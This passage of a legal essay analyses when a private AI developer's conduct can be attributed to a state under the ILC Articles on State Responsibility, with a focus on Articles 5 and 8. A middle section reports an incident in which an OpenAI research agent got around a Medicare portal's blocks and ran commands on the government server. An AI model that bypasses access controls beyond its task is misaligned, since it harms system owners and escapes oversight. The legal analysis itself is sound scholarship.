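# When a private AI developer's conduct counts as an act of a state: the ILC Articles on State Responsibility

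## What makes an act the act of a state

The international law of state responsibility governs when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes to others. Its main text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which lawyers usually call the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts who codify and develop international law, completed the 59 articles in 2001.

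The Articles matter for artificial intelligence because private companies build most of the advanced AI models, while international law binds mainly states. Suppose a company's model breaks into a foreign ministry's server. The injured state's own courts may be able to deal with the company. But to bring a claim against another state, the injured state has to show either that the company's conduct was legally the conduct of that other state, or that the other state's own officials did something wrong, such as by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

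Lawyers call the first of these attribution. In cybersecurity the same word means finding out who was technically behind an intrusion, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Even conclusive proof of which company's model did the damage does not establish whether any state is responsible.

### The two elements

Article 1 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) makes a state internationally responsible for each internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that (a) is attributable to the state under international law and (b) breaches an international obligation of that state. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, considered these two elements in the same order in 1980, in the case the United States brought over the seizure of its embassy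 in Tehran. It asked first how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

The definition of an internationally wrongful act mentions neither damage nor fault. Whether damage is required depends on the obligation, according to the Commission's commentaries on the articles, which the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) collects together with court decisions that refer to them. If a treaty obliges a state to enact a uniform law and the state does not enact it, the state is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. The same is true of intent. Genocide requires intent because the Genocide Convention defines it that way, but where an obligation contains no mental element, only the act counts. Developers tend to describe incidents with their AI models as unintended,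 but whether that matters between states depends on the obligation in question.

An omission can be an act of the state just as an action can. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its territorial waters and did nothing to warn other states. The Commission observes that cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts. A state's duty to prevent private harm from AI falls under this rule, because an official's failure to act is the state's own conduct, whether or not anything the company did can be attributed to the state.

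The two elements rest on a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out states' obligations, such as not to invade, not to torture and to protect embassies. Secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what follows. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Commission wrote only secondary rules. So the ILC Articles contain no prohibition that an AI developer could infringe. They also cover any subject matter. If states agreed to ban some AI behaviour, the general rules on attribution would apply to the ban unless the treaty included a special rule, as Article 55 allows.

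Even specialists still confuse attribution with the standard of liability. In 2002, a committee reviewing the award in an investment case against Argentina criticized the arbitrators for writing of "a strict liability of attribution". The committee pointed out that attribution, which determines only whose conduct it was, has nothing to do with the standard of liability. Whether a state is liable strictly or only for failing to take reasonable care depends on the primary rule.

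### The standing of the ILC Articles

The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001, annexed the text, and commended it to governments, but left open whether to turn it into a more formal instrument. It did much the same in 2004, 2007 and 2010.

The ILC Articles get their authority mostly from use. The UN Secretariat counted 154 instances between 1973 and January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries. The UN Secretary-General's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025) is a further compilation of such decisions. In a 2008 case against Tanzania, an investment tribunal called the Articles a codification of customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than through a treaty. In a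 2007 case against Mexico, another tribunal described them as largely a restatement of custom and partly "progressive development". The second description seems better. It leaves a government room to argue that a particular article goes beyond custom, though a good deal of case law would be against that argument.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly again considered whether to turn the ILC Articles into a treaty. Resolution 77/97 had put the item on the agenda of its eightieth session and provided for a working group to examine a possible convention "with a view to taking a decision". The Assembly's legal committee discussed the item at four meetings between 10 October and 21 November, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page. Speaking for the United States in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), Thornton said the text offered "useful guidance"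 and noted that views still differed, with some states in favour of a diplomatic conference. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) ranked the Articles among the Commission's most important achievements.

The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* meeting record shows that the committee adopted its draft resolution without a vote on 21 November 2025, and its list of resolutions shows that the Assembly adopted resolution 80/159 on the item on 15 December. An Assembly resolution cannot by itself make a treaty, which states would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify. At the end of 2026 the ILC Articles therefore have the same legal form as in 2001, and they bind states to the extent that they reflect custom.

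### Private conduct and the routes to attribution

A state is a legal person that cannot act by itself. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1923 that "States can act only by and through their agents and representatives." Attribution determines whose conduct counts as the state's. The Commission calls it a normative operation, meaning that lawyers apply a rule and do not simply trace causes. International law also treats the state as one unit, so a government cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the ministry at fault is a separate legal person under domestic law.

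As a general rule, the conduct of private persons is not the conduct of the state. Chapter II of the ILC Articles sets out the grounds of attribution, which do not include nationality, place of incorporation, or the location of a company's offices or servers. A company incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco does not act for the United States for that reason alone, any more than an American tourist who commits a burglary in Rome does. Otherwise, every government would be responsible for the conduct of everyone on its territory and would have to police private life accordingly.

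The Rankin case of 1987 illustrates how attribution limits a state's responsibility. After the Iranian revolution, a special tribunal in The Hague heard claims by American nationals against Iran. The agreement that set up the tribunal excluded injuries caused by popular movements that were not an act of Iran's government. The tribunal described this exclusion as a restatement of the customary requirement that a state answers only for wrongful conduct attributable to it. Claimants therefore had to show more than that hostile crowds had frightened them out of the country. The tribunal looked at the specific acts that had led each person to leave and asked whether those acts were attributable to Iran.

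Five of the articles in Chapter II could matter for an AI developer.

| Article | When the conduct counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| 4 | The person or body is an organ of the state, in any branch and at any level of government. |
| 5 | Domestic law empowers a body that is not an organ to exercise governmental authority, and it acts in that capacity at the time. |
| 7 | An organ, or a body under Article 5, acts in that capacity but exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. |
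| 8 | A person or group in fact acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. |
| 11 | The state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own, and only to that extent. |

The remaining three articles have little to do with technology companies. They cover organs that one state lends to another (Article 6), people who step in when the authorities have collapsed (Article 9) and insurrections (Article 10). Article 7 differs a little from the others in the table because it rules out the defence that an official exceeded their authority, rather than adding a new class of persons.

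An ordinary private AI company is not an organ of any state, so most of the argument is about which powers are governmental (Article 5) and how much state control is enough (Article 8). The Commission accepts that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, which could matter for a developer that works for more than one government.

### Attribution without a breach

A claimant that succeeds on one of these routes has shown that the conduct is an act of the state, but must still show that the act breached an international obligation. Under Article 12, a breach exists when an act of the state does not conform to what one of its international obligations requires, whatever the obligation's origin. Article 13 adds that the obligation must bind the state when the act occurs, so a prohibition that enters into force in 2028 does not make conduct in 2026 wrongful.

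Proposals for AI rules are often red lines, meaning prohibitions on specific AI behaviours or uses. No treaty in force at the end of 2026 appears to impose such a prohibition on states generally. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but it is not a treaty.

A state whose AI crossed a proposed red line could still breach older rules of international law, which require states to respect one another's sovereignty and forbid them to intervene by coercion in one another's affairs or use force against one another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached all three rules, in a case Nicaragua brought over American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours.

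States disagree about how far sovereignty extends to computer networks. Some governments hold that an intrusion into state systems can violate it. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, said in a 2018 speech that he was not persuaded that the general principle yields a specific rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. If he is right, an intrusion that coerces nobody may breach no obligation of this kind, even when a state's own intelligence service carries it out. For much of what AI agents might do on foreign networks, this disagreement could matter as much as any rule of attribution.

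States also have a duty to prevent significant harm across borders. A United Nations climate resolution (2026) treated this duty as binding under customary law and a breach of it as an internationally wrongful act. The resolution is about greenhouse gases, though, so applying the duty to harm that travels through networks requires a further argument.

Under Article 3, international law determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, so an act may be lawful at home and still be wrongful. Likewise, a crime under national law does not automatically breach an obligation that one state owes another.

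### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, got into non-public parts of an Australian government server. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions, such as browsing or running code, with little human supervision. Reuters described the breach as the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, in *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, published in The Straits Times. OpenAI admits that the agent was its own, so technical attribution is not in dispute.

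The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. It puts the intrusion at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and most discussion since give the date as 18 June.

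The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's universal health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the agent "found a way around those blocks". According to OpenAI, the model sent instructions through the public interface, without an account or password, and the server carried them out. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

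OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and Australian ministers have also called the impact minor. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agent's contacts with other government sites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That fits poorly with the later timeline, in which the agent tried to access non-public data there.

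OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for almost two months. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then reviewed billions of agent evaluation and training runs. It found the intrusion on about 11 August. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email that reached a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 am. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the intrusion until nine days after the email. Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September and said that he had conveyed "Australia's extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

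"There will obviously be legal consequences on it," he also said, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), reported him saying that an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age consulted, thought a prosecution would be very difficult. An AI agent has no legal personality and so no intent or knowledge of its own. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, even if nobody there had directed or foreseen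 what the agent did.

The consequences so far concern future incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties, and will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer that day when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also asserts that the agent broke no current law,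 though no court has ruled on that.

All of this is Australian domestic law directed at a company. The Australian government did not blame the United States as a state in any of the reported statements from September to the end of November. Albanese took his complaint to Altman, and Reuters, in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, wrote of friction between Australia and US technology companies. Australia's cyber agency names governments when it thinks they are behind hacking. Its annual threat report lists hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to AFP's 27 October story in The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The agency's report treats the "unintended actions of AI agents" as a new and separate kind of threat.

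## Who acts when an AI model acts on its own

Nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal, yet the Australian government treated OpenAI as responsible for the intrusion. Under the law of state responsibility, treating an agent's act as someone else's requires a legal basis. The ILC Articles attribute the conduct of organs, persons, groups and entities to states, and an AI model does not fit easily into any of these categories.

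The main obstacle is that the Commission's commentary on Article 2 requires "some action or omission" by one or more people behind every act of the state. The organs in Article 4 (ministries, armies and courts) and the entities in Article 5 (mostly agencies and companies) all consist of people. Bérénice Boutin concludes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can be responsible for a harmful event only if a human act or omission lies behind it.

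*Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents built to refuse any action that would breach a treaty, reads the same sentence more loosely. The Commission asked for "some" human action, which need not mean human action at every step. Somebody nearly always configures, prompts or launches a model, so on this reading any system in use today would probably meet the requirement. The two readings differ only where the human contribution is very remote, and lawyers disagree mostly about such cases.

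### Instrument, agent or person

The simplest answer is that a model is an instrument and its output is the conduct of whoever deploys it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* takes this view, describing such capabilities as "tools used by human beings". A guided missile strike, for example, is the conduct of the soldiers who launch the missile, and because they are organs of the state, it is also the state's conduct.

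Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply the same reasoning to cyber weapons. They argue that when a military cyber command uses an autonomous system, Article 4 settles attribution because the command is an organ of the state, regardless of who or what carried out the action. They warn against relying on Article 8 (instructions, direction or control), which is meant for people outside the state's structure. The International Court of Justice applies Article 8 strictly, so invoking it against a state's own military would make the case harder to prove.

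*Treaty-Following AI* uses Article 8 as one of several possible ways to attribute an AI agent's conduct to a state. A state that runs an AI agent gives it instructions, supplies the computing power it needs to run, and can in principle shut it down in the middle of an operation. A government that backs a foreign militia cannot shut it down this way and has to rely on threatening to withdraw its support. This is a good argument that states control their AI agents, but Malik and colleagues seem right that a claimant does not need it when the state's own officials run the system.

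Magdalena Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, instead suggests treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, akin to an organ, so that its conduct would be directly attributable to the state. By fully autonomous weapons she means systems that can change their own rules of operation and that nobody can stop once they engage a target. No such weapons existed when she wrote.

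Pacholska's example is a military base with a defence system that can fire at people as well as missiles. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base at night, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander consults human sentries, who wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and then authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval. She argues that the wrongful conduct in this second version is the commander's decision to use the system. The commander is an organ of the state, so existing law already makes the state responsible.

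The agent theory is therefore not needed to make the state responsible. Pacholska proposes it out of fairness to commanders, who could face a military court when a weapon malfunctioned even if it had passed its legal review and they had used it in conditions just like those of its tests. This argument is not entirely convincing, because a state can be responsible for an officer's act without anyone punishing the officer. Criminal liability usually requires a guilty mind, which is usually unnecessary for state responsibility.

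The legal basis is also weak. In a 1949 opinion about the United Nations, the International Court of Justice defined an agent broadly, as any person through whom the organization acts, and the Commission's commentaries often refer to "organs or agents". Pacholska would read Article 4 as covering both and would extend "agent" to objects. But the Court wrote "any person", and she acknowledges that her proposal is about what the law should be. Samuli Haataja, whose argument *Treaty-Following AI* recounts, relies instead on the word "entity", which he thinks is wide enough to include autonomous software even if it has no separate legal status. Rohit Gupta objects in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that every such term in the ILC Articles ultimately refers to human beings. He thinks the proposal needs another basis in international law and that neither scholar has supplied one.

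Jaemin Lee, an international lawyer whose view Gupta also discusses, regards state responsibility for AI as unsettled because it depends on what AI becomes. Lee argues that AI systems may one day escape human control to the point where they seem to require legal personality, and that it would then be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions it neither knew of nor controlled.

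Lee's argument combines legal personality with loss of control, and only loss of control seems to be a serious difficulty. Soldiers and officials are legal persons, and their official conduct is still attributable to the state, so a government could not escape responsibility by giving its AI agents personality under domestic law. International personality would be a bigger change, since it might make the agent answerable in its own right. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this unlikely, because states have not granted such personality even to corporations, and counterproductive, because it would separate the agent from the state that uses it. As for loss of control, Article 7 already makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders. Whether that rule could apply to a machine depends on whether the machine counts as an organ or entity.

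States could avoid the argument by agreeing on a special rule, as Article 55 allows. They have done so for damage caused by space objects. Pacholska points out that no general rule of international law makes states responsible for the objects they own, and mentions strict liability for damage by animals, which many national laws impose, as a possible model. A general treaty of this kind would probably take years, so for now lawyers have to work with the ILC Articles.

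### Boutin's framework and its critics

Boutin starts from the premise that attribution requires a causal link between a human act or omission and the breach. She then looks for the people whose decisions influenced the outcome, and who they are depends on how the system works.

| How the system works | Example | Whose conduct connects it to the state |
|---|---|---|
| An operator has direct and genuine control. | Object recognition that assists a soldier who can also see the scene | The operator |
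| The system acts alone once somebody activates it. | Air defence that fires automatically at incoming threats | Those who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
| An operator accepts or rejects the system's recommendations. | Software that suggests targets | The operator, or those who adopted the system if the operator's approval is a formality |
| A future system acts independently, beyond human control. | None yet | Perhaps nobody, in which case the system itself might count as the state's agent |

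Responsibility moves up the chain of command as the operator's influence shrinks. An operator who has seconds to abort an automatic launch, and little idea of what is happening, has no meaningful control over it. An operator who approves targets from a system that processes more data than any person could check may simply follow its suggestions. In both cases Boutin focuses on the officials who chose the system, because they could ask about its limitations and decide when and how the military should use it.

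The drones in the war in Ukraine appear to work like her air defence example. According to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago, probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed people. A Ukrainian drone maker explained that people select an area and AI identifies the targets within it. If the person who chose the area and launched the drones belonged to a state's armed forces, attributing the strike to that state should not be difficult. Whether the strike was lawful is a separate question.

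Boutin writes that the link to human conduct could be "too vague and weak" for attribution if AI systems became independent entities that evolved beyond human control, but argues that their conduct could still be attributable to the state directly. The system would count as acting on the state's instructions or under its control (Article 8), and Article 7 could cover a system that exceeded its instructions. She concludes that state responsibility has no "responsibility gap". Gupta claims on Verfassungsblog that Boutin "absolves" the state when a fully autonomous system commits a violation beyond its mandate, but Boutin's text does not support this. Other scholars, unlike Boutin, have denied that a state is responsible for a fully autonomous machine that it does not directly control.

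Gupta has nonetheless found the weak point in the framework. Boutin offers a solution for such systems but dislikes it, because it treats AI as an agent with some subjectivity of its own and she would rather preserve the role of humans. In the most extreme case, her conclusion that there is no gap therefore depends on a theory she does not recommend.

Paola Gaeta, another international lawyer, has a simpler answer, according to Gupta. She argues that a fully autonomous system's conduct is attributable to the state because a state official deployed it, just as with less autonomous systems. Her approach ties attribution to a human and does not require treating a machine as an agent. It also removes an incentive for governments to give their weapons more autonomy, which could otherwise reduce their legal exposure.

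Gupta objects more fundamentally that causation has no place in attribution. The Commission distinguished attribution from factual causation, and Pacholska also writes that a claimant need not prove a causal link. A soldier's official conduct is attributed to the state because the soldier is a state organ, whether or not a superior caused it.

This objection is correct, but it does not fully answer Boutin. She is mostly concerned with an earlier step, establishing what the soldier did. The ILC Articles contain no rule on that because the answer is usually obvious from the facts. But if a system picks its own target hours after launch, somebody still has to explain why the deaths are part of the soldier's conduct and not merely something that happened afterwards. Pacholska avoids this difficulty by locating the breach in the decision to use a weapon whose targets the commander cannot foresee.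 That works for obligations to take precautions, but an obligation to achieve a result, such as not damaging another state's systems, seems to require some connection between the deployment and the damage. That connection may be a question of breach, though, and not of attribution.

### What the autonomous weapons talks add

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2019 their group of experts produced eleven guiding principles, although it could not agree on a definition of the weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. A separate summit on military AI adopted almost the same principle in 2024.

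If a government accepts this principle, it can hardly argue that its weapon was the only responsible party. But the principle is about human responsibility in general and does not settle which humans are responsible or when their conduct is a state's. In 2022 the group declared that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving these weapons entails that state's responsibility. *Treaty-Following AI* cites this as a sign that governments may come to accept AI systems as agents of the state. That reads a lot into the statement, which essentially applies Article 1 of the ILC Articles to these weapons and assumes that the act is a state's.

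The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, where governments had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argued in an op-ed that current proposals do not address weapons that operate without human control. It is unclear whether the conference adopted anything on state responsibility, but if it did not, the 2022 statement still stands.

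### From model to company, and from company to state

The systems discussed so far belong to a state, usually to its armed forces. When the developer is a private company, a claimant has to establish both that the model's act is the company's and that the company's act is the state's. *Treaty-Following AI* expressly leaves aside agents that private actors deploy, and such agents fall largely outside the scope of the military literature.

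Lawyers have made some progress on attributing a model's conduct to a company. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, published by a legal technology centre at Stanford University. They argue that a court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the company that developed or deployed it without making the agent a legal person. Courts already impute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and hold employers liable for what their employees do. Under this approach, a company could not escape liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously. The proposal concerns civil liability and no court is bound to follow it, but it seems sensible.

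It would still not attribute the model's conduct to the state, and neither would the theories about military systems. If the model is an instrument, it is the company's. If it is an agent, it is also the company's, because a state's agent in the sense of the 1949 opinion carries out a function that a state organ gave it. If it is a legal person, it is a private one, whose conduct is generally not attributed to a state. Proof that a company is responsible for its model therefore gives an injured state no claim against the company's home state unless one of the grounds in Chapter II applies.

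*Treaty-Following AI* argues that instructions, computing power and an off switch are good evidence of control over an AI agent. When OpenAI runs an agent for its own work, OpenAI controls all three, so they connect the agent to the company but do not help a claimant connect it to the United States. For that, the claimant would need other evidence, such as a government instruction to OpenAI or a law that gave the company public powers.

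A company may be acting for a state even when it is unclear whether its model's actions count as the company's own. Suppose a government tells a company to map a foreign network, and the company's model goes on to delete files there. The government might argue that the deletion was a machine accident, not the company's conduct. The best answer to that argument is to treat the model as the company's instrument. Whether the deletion exceeded the government's instructions would be a separate dispute.

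If a state's cyber command runs a commercial model itself, its officers are state organs and the developer is only a supplier, like a rifle manufacturer. Attribution depends on who deploys the model rather than who trained it. Boutin argues that a state buying such a system for military use also has a duty to find out whether the technology can comply with the state's international obligations, and that neither trade secrecy nor technical complexity excuses it from asking. Arrangements in which company engineers operate a model for a ministry, on the company's servers, are harder to classify. A claimant might have to show who actually decided what the model would do.

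### Whether a breach requires intent

Even where attribution is straightforward, a state might say that it never meant any harm. Tsvetelina van Benthem raised this problem in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, published on 2 October 2026 on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. She notes that the recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI developer, have concerned companies, or companies and governments. She then imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats, and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. This raises the question of whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent.

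The ILC Articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent depends on the rule on sovereignty itself. Van Benthem uses the rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that rule, a state violates another state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. "Usurping" suggests a purpose, but "infringing" and "interfering" describe results, so they could cover a model that damages a foreign server or disrupts an election office without anyone having planned it.

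The law on the use of force supports judging operations by their effects. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a shift in that law from intention to effects, and argues that AI reinforces the shift because opaque and autonomous systems can make mental states impossible to determine. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise expects the lawfulness of a cyber operation to depend generally on the nature and extent of its effects. If effects also determine whether an operation breaches sovereignty, the unplanned operation in van Benthem's example is as much a breach as a planned one. The ban on intervention is different, because it is difficult to see how a state could coerce another unknowingly.

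Some rules do take intention into account, as Pacholska shows for the rule that attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians. In 2017, the High Court in London described the rule as one against intentional attacks. Pacholska considers it defensible that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule, which would excuse the commander who relied on the sentries. However, this rule prohibits *directing* attacks at civilians, which implies an aim, and the rule on sovereignty has no such verb.

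If a breach of sovereignty did require intent, a tribunal would have to decide whose intent counted. In van Benthem's example, the operators knew nothing. Gervais and Nay, in the paper that Mondaq describes, propose inferring intent from an AI system's behaviour, including how far it exceeded its directions and how persistently it worked around obstacles to its goal. Under that test, an agent that got past a portal's blocks would probably be found to have intent. But they had domestic courts in mind, and an international tribunal might well decline to look for intent in a machine. If only human intent counted, a state could stay within the law by deploying systems its own officials did not understand. This is a strong reason to judge breaches of sovereignty by their effects.

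Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be individually criminally responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. Malik and colleagues point out that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. The commander might then escape conviction even though the operation was attributable to the state and breached its obligations.

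Van Benthem assumes that states have an obligation to respect sovereignty, which not every government accepts for cyber operations. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains the disagreement as a trade-off. A binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions, while rejecting or limiting the rule leaves the state freer to operate in other countries' networks. Governments that reject the rule have presumably been thinking of operations they choose to carry out. When an AI model carries out an operation that no one planned, these governments have the same legal freedom but don't get the benefit of a chosen operation, and rejecting the rule leaves them exposed to other states' accidents.

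## Private companies that exercise governmental authority (Article 5)

Article 5 is an exception to the rule that private conduct is not the conduct of a state. It covers companies that a government has given some of its powers. If a government hires a firm to run a prison, for example, the state is responsible under international law for how the firm's guards treat the prisoners.

Without this exception, governments could escape their obligations by outsourcing. According to the commentary on Article 5 in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility*, the German government made this point before the 1930 Hague Conference, an early attempt to codify international law. It argued that it did not matter whether a state policed an area itself or left the job to an autonomous body, and mentioned private railway companies with their own police. Privatization later made the problem more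 common. In 1998 James Crawford, who oversaw the last stage of drafting the ILC Articles, told the Commission that governments did not want it to narrow the rules on attribution.

### The three conditions

Article 5 applies to a person or entity that is not an organ of the state but is "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority". Its conduct is an act of the state under this article only if it "is acting in that capacity in the particular instance". A claimant therefore has to prove that the state's law gave the company the power, that the power is governmental, and that the company was using it during the conduct in question.

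Article 5 covers a company that uses its own discretion, even if the state does not control it, and the company's ownership matters little. Article 8, by contrast, requires instructions, direction or control by the state, and the International Court of Justice requires effective control of the specific operation. Maddocks (2019), in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, observes that Article 5 may therefore be easier to prove. A claimant who has the statute or contract that delegated the power does not need evidence of what officials told the company to do.

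### Whether a contract is enough

Under the first condition, the law must authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. A general permission is not enough. A person who uses force in self-defence does not act for the state just because the criminal law allows it, nor does a company just because the law regulates its industry. The Commission therefore calls Article 5 "a narrow category".

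A statute that names a company and lists its powers clearly meets the condition. But governments usually outsource by contract, which is an agreement between two parties rather than a law. The Commission evidently thought a contract could be enough, since it gives the example of security firms "contracted to act as prison guards". Maddocks, a British Army officer who examines the problem for private military and security companies, concludes that a contract is enough if domestic law allowed the agency to make it. Crawford took much the same view, treating the law behind the contract as the law that empowers the company. That law varies between countries. The British government can make such contracts under its executive powers, without a statute, while some other governments need specific legislation.

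Lawyers disagree more about how precise the delegation has to be. Crawford did not think the law had to define the company's role exhaustively. Maddocks agrees, because otherwise few delegations would qualify. She thinks a contract for armed guards should specify whom or what they protect, their equipment and whether they may use force, but need not set out their daily patrols.

Viñuales takes a stricter view in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*. He argues that broad or implicit authorisation is not enough, and that the delegation must cover the kind of act the claimant complains about. In Unión Fenosa v. Egypt, one of his examples, the claimant tried to attribute to Egypt a gas supply agreement made by the national oil company. The tribunal refused because the claimant could not point to any provision of Egyptian law specifically authorising the company to make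 the agreement in the exercise of public authority.

The two scholars disagree less than they may seem to, since Viñuales also accepts that a contract can confer governmental authority. A contract to interrogate detainees would probably satisfy both. A contract for "AI support services" that let the agency decide the tasks later might satisfy neither, unless the later task orders were precise and had a basis in domestic law.

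Maddocks would extend Article 5 to cases where a government delegates power without a legal basis. In 2011 the Syrian government armed an estimated 10,000 civilians, known as the Shabbiha, and used them alongside its security forces to crush demonstrations. They were doing police work for the state, but apparently no Syrian law empowered them to do it. Under the wording of Article 5, their conduct would not be attributable to Syria. Under Article 8, a claimant would need evidence that Syria instructed them or controlled them in the particular operations. A government could therefore be better off delegating its powers illegally than legally, which Maddocks considers anomalous. She argues that any positive act of empowerment should count, including supplying equipment or allowing a group to use cyber tools that the state has developed.

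This would be a sensible rule, but there is little evidence that it is already the law. Maddocks notes that the International Court of Justice described Article 5 in two judgments, in 2005 and 2007, without mentioning domestic law. But in both cases the Court was explaining that Article 5 did not apply, so it had little reason to list every element. She also relies on the 1925 Zafiro case, in which a tribunal held the United States responsible for the crew of a merchant ship because the ship was supplying the US Navy. But the tribunal also called the United States highly culpable for letting the crew ashore without effective control, which sounds more like a finding that the navy itself was at fault.

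The drafting history is also mixed. Ago's 1971 draft did not require empowerment by law. The Commission added the requirement three years later without explaining it clearly, and Japan later asked for its removal. Crawford considered removing it in 1998 but kept it, partly because he thought that Article 8 would cover bodies that act for the state in fact. Maddocks acknowledges that her reading does not fit the words of Article 5. Viñuales rejects informal delegation altogether, and a claimant would be unwise to count on a tribunal accepting it.

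This matters for AI developers because much of their cooperation with governments could be informal. Maddocks describes public-private partnerships in cybersecurity without contracts. If a developer passed information about hackers to an intelligence agency, or closed certain accounts at an official's request, a claimant might find no delegation of power and would have to try Article 8 instead.

Subcontracting complicates attribution further, since a developer's model may reach an agency through a larger contractor. According to Maddocks, a subcontractor's conduct can be attributed to the state if the original delegation allowed subcontracting. If it did not, attribution is unclear and may depend on whether the government knew about the arrangement and tolerated it.

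### What makes a power governmental

The Commission deliberately left "governmental authority" undefined because what people regard as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions. These views can change quickly. Ago's examples in 1971 included public transport and the post, which few people would now consider governmental. If the test were simply what governments usually do, every round of outsourcing would reduce their responsibility. Ago warned in 1974 that it would be absurd for a state to be responsible when its own organs performed a public function but not when another body did so.

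The Commission named four factors for identifying governmental authority. In 2020 the tribunal in Ortiz v. Algeria explained each, drawing on earlier cases and scholarship. Maddocks considers only the first factor really useful.

| Pointer | The tribunal's reading in Ortiz v. Algeria | Maddocks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
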